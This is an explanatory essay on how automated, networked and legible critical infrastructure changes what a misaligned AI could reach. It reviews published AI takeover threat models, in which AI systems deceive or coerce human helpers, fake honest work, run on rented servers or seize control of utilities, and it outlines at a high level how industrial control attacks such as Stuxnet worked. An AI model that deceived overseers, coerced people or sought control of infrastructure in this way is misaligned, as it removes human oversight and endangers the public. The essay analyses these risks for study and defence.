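# How the digitization of critical infrastructure changes what a misaligned AI could reach

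## How software comes to act on physical systems

Critical infrastructure is the machinery, facilities and information systems that government, public health and the economy depend on, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals, ports and payment networks. Under a 2001 US statute, a system or asset qualifies if its incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The federal government sorts these systems into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of the infrastructure in them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. Over several decades, the owners have computerized much of the routine operation of this equipment and connected many of the computers to outside networks.

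That history matters to the study of AI risk because an AI system is software. It can affect the physical world only through machines it can command, money it can move, or people who act for it. How much an AI system could do if it went wrong therefore depends on both the AI and how the world around it works.

### Reach and motive

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. In one trivial example, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The extreme case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over humanity's future, with or without human extinction. Policy documents more often use the looser phrase "loss of control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety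 Research Priorities* (2026) applies both to AI systems that actively undermine human control and to societies that passively give it away.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that would all have to be met for AI systems to undermine human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. A software system's reach is the set of lasting physical or institutional effects it can bring about from where it runs, and it depends mostly on the deployment environment. A model that runs a regional grid has a great deal of reach even if it is well behaved, whereas a thoroughly misaligned model that can act only through a chat window may have very little.

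In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organization RAND, describes how his team asked whether an AI could exterminate humanity, leaving aside whether it would try. They concluded that it would need the motive, meaning extermination as an objective, and three capabilities: control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and conceal it, and the ability to carry on without human support.

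It is useful to consider an AI system's reach separately from its motives because engineers can trace cables and administrators can list what an account may do, while developers cannot yet give firm assurances about how a model will behave. Reach also matters when there is no harmful motive. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the safety organization Apollo Research, points out that malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. A malfunctioning system with wide permissions can do widespread damage. The separation is imperfect, though, because an AI system skilled at hacking or persuasion could acquire connections that nobody gave it, and a wiring diagram shows only the ones it starts with.

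### The equipment

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, unlike the office computing that handles email and payroll. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes building automation and door-access systems in this category, along with systems used in factories and railways.

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers and operator stations that run a plant, grid or pipeline. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how these parts work together. Sensors take measurements, such as the pressure in a gas pipeline. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, receives the readings and sends commands to actuators, which are the motors, valves and heaters that change the physical process.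 If the pressure drops, the PLC speeds up the pumps, following a rule that an engineer programmed into it. Operators monitor the process on screens and can change the rules from there. A database called the data historian can store the readings, the commands and any changes the operators make.

Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate control layer that shuts the process down when it leaves safe limits. If that layer is connected to the network, an intruder may be able to interfere with it. But a mechanical relief valve opens under pressure regardless of any commands sent over the network, and Cary and Cebul note that such devices limit the destruction any cyberattack can cause.

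Early operational technology ran in isolation, with no network connection to the outside (an air gap), and used specialized hardware and proprietary protocols. Owners then adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols, partly for cost and performance and partly to connect the systems to head offices and give staff remote access. According to NIST, the newer systems are significantly less isolated than the older ones.

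### Automation, networking and legibility

The word "digitization" is often used for three changes that can happen separately. Automation means a machine carries out a step. Networking means someone can command that step remotely. Legibility is the extent to which a system's state and behaviour are recorded in a form that software can read and use to make predictions.

A float valve in a water cistern is automatic, but it is neither networked nor legible. Rising water lifts the float, which shuts the inlet. Nobody can control the valve from another town or look up what it did in the past. The engine telegraph on an old steamship was only networked. An officer on the bridge moved a lever, which moved a pointer on a dial in the engine room, and engineers there worked the throttle by hand. A library is only legible if its staff have typed the catalogue into a computer with no network connection.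 A program on that computer could list what is on every shelf, but people still have to fetch the books, and nobody outside the building can send for one.

When a modern plant buys a new controller to automate a process, it usually gets networking and data logging as well. Owners can still remove each one separately. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has urged water utilities to take publicly exposed programmable logic controllers (PLCs) off the internet, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. Doing so removes some of a utility's networking but leaves its automation in place.

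### The five conditions of reach

For a program to have a lasting effect on something physical, five conditions have to hold:

- Access: there is a connection along which a command can travel.
- Authority: the equipment, or the institution behind it, accepts the command as valid.
- Legibility: the program can find out what state the system is in and what a command is likely to do.
- Actuation: something, whether a motor or a person, carries the command out.
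- Persistence: the effect outlasts people's attempts to correct it.

Access to a system is different from authority over it. Stix and colleagues call the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world its "affordances", and its authorizations to use them its "permissions". An AI assistant that can see a waterworks' readings, but whose account cannot change any settings, has access but no authority over the pumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction and adds criticality, the importance of the connected system. Criticality affects how much harm a command causes, but not whether the command works.

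An attendant might at first run the pump that fills a small town's water tank, starting and stopping the flow with a hand wheel and writing the tank level in a paper log. Later the town installs a programmable logic controller (PLC) that reads a level sensor and switches a motor. The PLC has no outside connection until the town links it to a remote management service, so that one operator can look after several sites from a laptop.

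| Condition | Hand wheel and paper log | Isolated controller | Remotely managed controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None | None, unless someone carries a device in | A standing connection |
| Authority | The attendant decides | The motor follows whatever program the controller holds | A valid login is enough to change the program or settings |
| Legibility | Ink on paper | Digital readings, available on site | Digital readings, available from afar |
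| Actuation | A person's arm | A motor | A motor |
| Persistence | Until the attendant turns the wheel back | Until someone on site corrects the program | Until someone cuts the connection and repairs what has changed |

The isolated controller changes actuation and authority, because a program's output now runs the motor and no person has to approve each action. It also makes the pump legible, but only to someone standing next to it. The pump is fully automatic, but the controller does not provide access from outside, so software elsewhere can do hardly more to it than it could to the hand wheel. The air gap depends on the habits of the staff, since a technician's laptop or a memory stick can carry a program across it.

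Remote management provides access to the equipment and makes it legible from a distance. Authority changes again because it now comes from a password, and the equipment cannot identify who is using it. Persistence also grows, since someone with a standing connection can repeat a change after the operator reverses it, or alter the login to lock the operator out. If the town still has the hand wheel and someone who knows how to use it, it can disconnect the controller and pump water manually. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a similar response by some US utilities, which switched to manual operation during a coordinated attack in July 2026. If the pump itself has broken, regaining control of the software will not restore the water supply.

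An AI could reach even the hand wheel by telephoning the attendant, posing convincingly as a supervisor, and asking them to turn it. The attendant would then be a human intermediary, a person who carries out a physical step for an AI, and would supply the access, authority and actuation that the equipment lacks. But the AI would have to deceive each attendant separately, and an attendant may call back to check.

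### One fault, many sites

Wear in a mechanical part such as a hand wheel affects only the waterworks that uses it. Software is copied, so two waterworks with the same controller have the same flaws, even if no cable connects them. When a shared flaw makes both fail, engineers call it a common-mode failure. In a cascade, failure spreads because one system depends on another, as when a power cut stops the pumps.

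Operators that share a supplier can share a single point of control as well as common flaws. A vendor that maintains equipment remotely has access to all its customers, and their equipment accepts its updates as valid. Whoever controls the update channel therefore gains access and authority at every site at once. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, extends this point to AI. If many operators rely on the same model, cloud provider or update channel, a compromise there exposes otherwise unconnected organizations. RAND similarly argues that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI.

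In heavy industry, the automation market is concentrated. Cary and Cebul cite an estimate that ten companies held 67 percent of global factory automation in 2019, but they put at least as much weight on the differences between sites. A company that makes the same product in two factories may have very different control systems in each, because the floor plans, regulations and machinery differ. In 2017 attackers targeted a safety device at a Middle Eastern oil and gas company. The same device was in use at 18,000 other sites, but the malware would not have worked there without modification.

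Both observations can be true, since they apply to different kinds of harm. Stopping equipment or locking out its operators takes little knowledge of the process it runs, so one technique may work in many places, but causing precise physical damage requires studying each plant. The July 2026 campaign against water systems looks like the cruder kind. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports more than 100 targets and some operational disruption. Variety among plants protects them only because an attacker must repeat the engineering work at each one, and that protection weakens if the work comes to take little effort.

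### Four outcomes

Stix and colleagues offer a way to distinguish a blackout from the end of human control, which arguments about AI and infrastructure often treat as differing only in scale. They grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their lowest grade, "deviation", covers harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, with human extinction as the example. They leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their scheme has no place for an AI takeover that leaves people alive, and four outcomes would cover the range better than these three grades.

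Local disruption affects a single plant, town or company, which restores service with its own staff or a neighbour's help. A boil-water notice is a typical case. Wide disruption affects many sites or whole regions at once, so repair crews and spare parts run short. It may kill a great many people, but human institutions are still in charge of the recovery, however badly it goes.

Lasting control means that AI systems hold decision-making power over humanity's future that people can no longer take back. Even widespread disruption does not by itself produce it. In the Second World War, Allied planners had persistent difficulty finding the few industrial targets whose loss would bring down the Axis economy, and the resilience of the whole system often blunted raids that hit their targets. Governments have trouble identifying the critical points even in their own countries. By 2006, a US database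 of key assets had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos. An attacker able to read the operators' own digital records might choose targets better, which is one reason legibility is among the conditions. But disabling infrastructure does not give an attacker control of it. Lasting control could equally come about without any disruption, if people had handed over enough authority and found that they could not withdraw it.

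Surviving without people is the most demanding outcome for an AI. It would require a self-sufficient AI population, which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes in a January 2026 post for the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* as AI systems with enough physical industry to maintain and copy themselves if every human were gone. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. But an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would lose the people who keep its power stations running.

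## What AI takeover arguments assume about the physical world

People who argue that AI could take over the world disagree about what it would need to control first. Some start from rented servers and bank accounts, others from a biology laboratory, a robot workforce or a military hacking tool. Most have in mind AI more capable than the systems now in public use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that judgment in September, alongside recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

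### A population on rented servers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sets motive aside and asks whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Karnofsky thinks AI about as capable as a skilled remote worker would be enough, because there could be so many copies of it.

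The number of copies depends on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that one copy then uses 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could also run some 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If training took a hundredth as much computation and running a copy took the same amount, the number would fall to about three million. But Karnofsky treats 300 million as a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more machines and find ways to run on less hardware.

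People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky says the AI systems would need an "AI headquarters" to survive that, a property where they could run servers and factories without being shut down. Human allies, won over with money, lies or threats, could buy the land and rent the machines in their own names, and the authorities would have trouble telling the site from any other business. Or the AI systems could stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing honest work. From either base, they would accumulate weapons, robots or hidden access to other people's computers until they could win outright.

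This plan relies on a few ordinary features of the digital economy: cloud companies rent computers to customers they never meet, banks and cryptocurrency networks move money on digital instructions, and much software has security holes. The plan does not require automated factories or a networked power grid. Karnofsky expects people to put AI in charge of many vehicles, robots and weapons, which would make a takeover easier, but he does not think the danger strictly depends on it. He suspects that a world with few AI systems might be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped copy would have plenty of computing power to rent and little competition for it.

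Karnofsky explains the final step least, although arming a headquarters well enough to deter a state is far less routine than renting servers. He mostly lists possibilities, such as weapons research, robot factories or a deal with a government, and calls the details speculative. He argues by analogy that we would worry if a population of skilled people about as large as ours, living on another planet, were trying to bring down civilization over the internet. How much we should worry depends on how many physical things they could affect through that connection.

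### Cyber agents that outlive their makers' control

Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) that a military hacking tool might do enormous damage without being superintelligent. They describe a fully autonomous agent that a state builds to plan and carry out cyber operations. States would probably aim it at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut these off gives them leverage over rivals. Smaller powers might also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates after an enemy has destroyed their leadership. Both motives push governments to field such agents before testing them properly.

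An autonomous tank or drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar liken losing control of one to an industrial accident. Software can copy itself and spread the parts of one model across machines in many countries, so defenders who clean up one network cannot be sure they have removed all of it. An agent split up this way would run slowly over unreliable connections, but Dubber and Lazar regard this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. In mid-2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought its weakest component was the ability to decide, without human direction, what to do once inside a network.

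Sceptics of AI takeover say autonomous systems are too brittle, because they fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks are unusually easy for software to read. Traffic follows published protocols and each packet carries labels, whereas a robot has to interpret camera images. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya, each only a few hundred kilobytes and unable to adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. That is good evidence that simple software can spread and disable computers. The evidence about machinery is weaker, because software cannot tell from a packet's labels what happens to a boiler when a particular valve closes.

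This argument depends more heavily on digitized infrastructure than any other here, because the agent both attacks networks and runs on them. It also stops short of takeover, since Dubber and Lazar count disasters on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as catastrophic and do not claim that the agent would end up governing anyone. Their point that software needs no supply lines of its own holds only while people keep electricity flowing to the computers it runs on. An agent that blacked out a continent would shut down many of its own copies once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

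### Keeping the power on

Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI, a population that could keep copying itself with every human gone, addresses this dependence. The definition in Planned Obsolescence includes the software, chips, chip factories, power supplies, and robots to build and maintain the equipment. At first the robots would only have to maintain existing buildings and power lines. Growth would require quartz mines, silicon wafers, lithography machines for making chips, new data centres and new power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a LessWrong series that uses US data on what each industry buys from the others, adds machine tools to make the parts, and roads and bridges to move them.

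As Cotra says, killing everyone before all this was in place would be self-defeating. An AI might still do it if its goal did not require its own survival, or if it misjudged how much it relied on people. But an AI with long-term plans would have a strong reason to keep humans alive until its robots worked.

An AI's self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run a power station with robots, but if utilities still employed people to do it, the AI could lose power when those people died. Cotra thinks that once AI can do the work, AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers will race to automate, and outside obstacles will delay them by a couple of years at most. AI systems might also manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems need.

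Cotra thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years and that it is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it to take longer. In their 2026 discussion for the magazine *Asterisk*, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

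Lee's doubts come partly from watching delivery robots. Six years earlier, he visited a university campus where the company Starship was delivering lunches in boxes on wheels, and he wrote that such machines seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since the hardware already worked. Humanoid robots have further to go. Their hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a human worker whose body lasts for decades. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the characteristics of a human worker, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

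Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, robots already being built could suddenly become useful. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate once everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, ten doublings would take output to about 10 million a year and the total ever built to about 20 million, ignoring breakdowns. That might be enough by Cotra's estimate, since she thinks an AI civilization would need millions of bodies, but it would fall well short of Lee's figure. The two therefore disagree about how many robots are necessary as well as how fast they will arrive.

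They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. A chip factory can be full of sensors and still have no record of this knowledge. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because chip production is such a valuable bottleneck, and that more capable systems could relearn the rest by trial and error. Her point about training is less convincing for obscure suppliers further up the chain, because the incentive to automate may be weaker there, as the interviewer Clara Collier pointed out. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots, the technology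 Lee doubts most.

### The people with earpieces

An AI may not need full self-sufficiency to stay in control. Cotra proposed a weaker milestone, in which an AI population gets by with a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or longer before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

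Lee did not accept the estimate of how many people an AI would need. He thought tens of millions was more likely, but said he did not really know. If the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the job that machines cannot do. The same goes for logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and pulling fibre through crawl spaces. Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people in it and track how the count changes.

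The earpiece society needs networking and legibility but very little automation, because the AI has to watch the work and talk to the workers, who do the physical tasks. Its weak point is authority, since a worker can take the earpiece out. The number of workers an AI needs therefore matters a great deal for takeover. Tens of millions of indispensable workers could stop an AI by refusing to work, and it could hardly threaten them all in secret. If it needed only a few hundred, Cotra points out, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough.

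### Factories made by biology

AI systems might also be able to do without robots. Cotra mentions that they might direct laboratory research leading to tiny machines that copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they take this possibility seriously.

These arguments begin with algae. An alga runs on sunlight, is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and can copy itself in less than a day. Its ribosomes are molecular machines that assemble proteins by following genetic instructions, and proteins can make other materials, including bone. So the manufacturing equipment already exists, and a designer who understood the instructions well enough could use it to build new things.

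Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that living things are far from the limits of what physics allows. Evolution can only make small changes that are each useful straight away. As a result, a nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, around the aorta and back up. Proteins hold their shape through forces at best a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler worked out what machines might be possible if someone could place atoms one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with that kind of technology could make microscopic factories that doubled in number every hour and joined together into larger structures such as power plants.

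Such factories would run on sunlight and air, without the electricity grid or human maintenance, so an AI that had them would be self-sufficient. It would need existing infrastructure only at the beginning, when it had to run on someone's computers and get a laboratory to make and test the first designs. A laboratory that took orders through software would make the laboratory work easier to arrange, but deceiving a technician might work just as well.

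The supplement acknowledges a gap between what physics permits and what an early superintelligence could build. Its "best guess" is that the problem is mostly one of thinking, with a fairly short testing phase. It also says that its case does not depend on this guess, and that the takeover story in the book gives the AI no general ability to build things atom by atom.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

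In his Understanding AI review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously but thinks the book goes wrong in expecting it to gain so much power over the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Yet they also argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution, and that AI models are unpredictable for similar reasons. Lee says the same must be true of custom organisms, so an AI would have to test its designs, and experiments are slow and often go wrong.

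The book's two claims do not quite contradict each other, because predicting what evolution will produce is different from designing an organism for a purpose. But a designer still has to find out whether the organism works, which is enough to support Lee's objection.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a general answer in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They accept that a mind that thinks thousands of times faster than ours would spend much of its time waiting for results. But they argue that it could shorten the wait by getting more out of existing data, finding quicker tests, running many rough ones at once, or building a device that would work whichever of its guesses turned out to be right. One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which did most of its mapping in the last two years with better methods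 and finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. The other is general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before the eclipse test of 1919, and which careful physicists could have accepted on that basis.

Neither example supports a timeline as short as a week. Einstein needed little data because planets obey a compact law, and nobody has found one like it for living cells. The genome project is a closer comparison, but it still took 13 years, and it sped up by using better equipment. Apart from thinking harder, most of the proposed shortcuts need laboratory capacity, and running hundreds of tests at once needs a lot of it. An AI trying to work quickly would therefore depend more on laboratories it could command than the single-order scenario suggests.

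Lee's other objection is that a rogue AI would start out with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have, and cleverness alone seldom makes up the difference. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman held the power, because only governments could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. Karnofsky has the better reply to this. Unlike Fermi, an AI could be copied many times, and a large population of AI workers could earn money and rent what it lacked.

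Lee also expects rival companies to match any leading model within months, so the AI would have to outwit humans "advised by the second-best AI". Yudkowsky and Soares think a few months' lead could be decisive if the first AI used it to build self-replicating machines. Karnofsky says rival models would not help if the AI systems cooperated against people. Lee answers that people can copy a model and give the copy different goals. Whether that would work depends on how well people could control the copies, not on the layout of power grids and laboratories.

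### Robots without nanotechnology

If Lee is right about biology, and AI never becomes vastly more intelligent than people, could it still wipe everyone out and rule afterwards? The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers this question. Microscopic machines appeal to writers of such scenarios because an AI could build them quickly and in secret, and they would work without people. An ordinary robot industry is large and conspicuous, so other countries would see it being built and could attack it while the AI still relied on vulnerable data centres and power lines.

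In the post's scenario, the AI therefore first takes over one country through a human front, such as a politician it advises. There it builds an economy of robots that make more robots, perhaps underground. It then attacks everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

The estimate that the robot stage "may take around 1 year" is hard to believe. The post gives no calculation for it, names chip factories as the main difficulty, and says that the robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. Even Cotra's forecast allows ten years, with companies all over the world openly working on the problem. The post does suggest that the AI could avoid the long and visible construction if people had already done it. If every household owned a robot, the AI would already have a workforce, and nobody would have had reason to be suspicious while it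 was growing.

According to the post, an AI without robots could still rule over living people, or kill everyone and itself. It would need robots only if it wanted to carry on in a world with no people.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for such a scenario in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the whole species had to die, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count.

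Nuclear weapons seemed unlikely to cause human extinction. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone, irradiate all the farmland or throw up as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, but an AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Heating the planet looked more feasible. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could arrange the production and hide it from international monitors.

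According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the full report at length, the researchers found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons but could not rule one out through disease. They called geoengineering a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

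RAND and Cotra give different reasons for requiring an AI to carry on without human support. Cotra asks what would happen to the AI after everyone had died, while RAND points out that the AI might not succeed in killing everyone. Killing the last survivors takes further action after society has begun to collapse, and by then, according to RAND, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A more automated world would weaken that obstacle.

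*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a rebuttal published by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that a superintelligence need not choose any of RAND's three methods and, more importantly, that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. One reader objected that losing control would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The reply was that whoever rules a population can order some of its members to make weapons to use against the rest.

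The rebuttal is right that control can come before killing, and that RAND's arithmetic does not address this. But Rotterdam is an awkward example, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, with soldiers and officials to run the occupation. An AI would need a substitute for them. The rebuttal mentions hired helpers, manipulated media and money from hacked banks, but does not explain how an AI could use these to create an occupying force.

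RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a robot insurgency also gives AI that kind of physical control, over robots, drones, and water and power systems. RAND ran the exercise four times, with players acting as senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise is useful for studying how a government might respond, but it cannot show how likely an AI is to gain that control, because the scenario assumes it.

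### Which arguments depend on digitization

These arguments rely on different parts of the digitized world. Dubber and Lazar's agent needs networked utilities. Karnofsky's population of AI workers needs remote computing and online payments, but not networked utilities. An AI that intends to outlive humanity needs automated industry, unless it can invent a substitute. Taking a waterworks' controllers off the internet would therefore help against Dubber and Lazar's agent but do very little to stop Karnofsky's AI workers from running on rented servers.

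The table shows how far each argument depends on infrastructure that people have already automated, networked or made legible, excluding the computers the AI initially runs on. "No claim" means the argument does not try to establish that outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Takeover Not Required* and writing on "gradual disempowerment" concern a separate route, in which people hand over control.

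| Argument | Local disruption | Wide disruption | Lasting control | Surviving without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers on rented servers (Cold Takes) | No claim | Faster with it: hacked computers are one weapon among several | Needs it: remote computing and online payments | No claim |
| Military cyber agents (Dubber and Lazar) | Needs it | Needs it | No claim | No claim |
| AI-built biological technology (If Anyone Builds It) | No claim | No claim | Faster with it: laboratories that take remote orders | Works without it, once the first factories run on sunlight and air |
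| A robot economy in one country (*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*) | No claim | No claim | Works without it: a human front takes power | Faster with it: the AI could build the robots itself, at greater risk |
| Self-sufficient AI and the earpiece society (Cotra and Lee) | No claim | No claim | Needs networking and legibility, but little automation, if people with earpieces do the work | Needs it on the robot route, where companies automate for profit |
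| Extinction by weapons, disease or heating (Scientific American) | No claim | Faster with it: the AI could also deceive the people in charge | No claim | Needs it: equipment must keep running as its maintainers die |
| Control first, killing later (*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*) | No claim | No claim | Faster with it: hacked banks and media help, but force or persuasion might be enough | No claim |

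## Industrial control systems: from network command to physical effect

To do what Dubber and Lazar fear, a rogue cyber agent that got into a utility's network would also have to make pumps, turbines or circuit breakers do something harmful and stop people from quickly fixing it. Human attackers have tried to do both, and investigators have published detailed accounts of several attempts.

### The path of a command

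To open a circuit breaker at a distant substation, an electricity company sends a command from an operator station to a controller near the breaker. The controller sends an electrical signal, and a mechanism pulls the breaker's contacts apart. An outsider usually has to get into the office network, which has to be open to email and remote workers, before reaching the operator station.

| Stage | What it checks | What it takes on trust | What an outsider has to find out |
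|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | A password, and sometimes a second proof of identity | That the person logging in is the employee | Which computers connect to the plant |
| Operator station | A login, and sometimes whether a setting is within an allowed range | The readings that controllers send | What each symbol on the screen stands for at this site |
| Controller | Often only that the message has the right format | That the message came from the plant's own staff | Which output drives which machine, and when the process becomes dangerous |
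| Valve or breaker | Nothing | The electrical signal | What moving it does to the rest of the plant |

Controllers accept commands so readily because many industrial protocols cannot confirm who sent a message. In February 2026 guidance quoted by the news site MeriTalk, CISA said that an intruder on such a network can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit. Secure versions of the protocols have existed for more than 20 years, but many owners have not adopted them.

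Software updates also protect industrial equipment less than they protect office computers. Robert Lee and Tim Conway helped investigate the first cyberattack to cut off electricity, in Ukraine in 2015. They report in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that 64 percent of patches for industrial equipment do not remove the risk, because the components were insecure by design. The figure comes from Lee's company, Dragos, which sells industrial security. An intruder may not need a software flaw, because anyone who takes over an operator's access can open breakers with the operator's own control software.

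Knowing which command to send is harder. In Cary and Cebul's example, an attacker who wants to burst a pipeline would have to know how much pressure the pipe can take, which pumps serve that stretch, how to address them, and which safety devices would activate. Specialists call this knowledge "process comprehension", and some attackers have spent up to seven months inside a network acquiring it.

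Even a well-informed intruder then has to get past equipment designed to prevent accidents. A protective relay watches a power line for faults and opens the breaker when it detects one. A safety instrumented system does a similar job in a refinery or chemical plant. Heavy machines and large volumes of water also take time to change speed or temperature, which gives operators a chance to notice a problem.

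### Stuxnet and the fragile rotors

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides an attack on machinery into three layers. The attacker uses ordinary computers to spread the malware, uses the control system to manipulate the process, and exploits a weakness in the machinery to damage it. At Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, the weak point was the centrifuge rotors, which spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute and often broke even without sabotage.

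Iran coped with centrifuge breakages by installing a protection system that isolated failing machines and released excess gas pressure. The first known version of the Stuxnet malware, submitted to a virus-checking site in 2007, took over that system. It raised the pressure while showing the control room a looped 21-second recording of normal readings. A second version, introduced in 2009, ran the rotors about a third too fast for 15 minutes and, a month later, slowed them almost to a standstill before bringing them back up to speed. Braking the rotors suddenly would have wrecked them, but Langner doubts that the motors' power supplies would have allowed it.

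Stuxnet's physical effect is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than it usually lost to breakage. They considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers the malware infected. He estimates that it set the nuclear programme back two years, although it did not significantly reduce the plant's output of enriched uranium. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in storage.

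Stuxnet took an enormous amount of work. Langner concludes that its makers must have tested it on a working copy of part of the plant, filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. They also needed people to carry it into the plant. The early version had to arrive on an engineer's laptop or a memory stick, and the later one spread through contractors who had legitimate business there.

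Those contractors also had other clients, and Stuxnet eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world. But its makers had written the destructive part for equipment arranged as it was at Natanz, so it could not damage the equipment at a cement works, for example. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group at Natanz, which would have made the first version useless even there.

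### Attacks on the protective equipment

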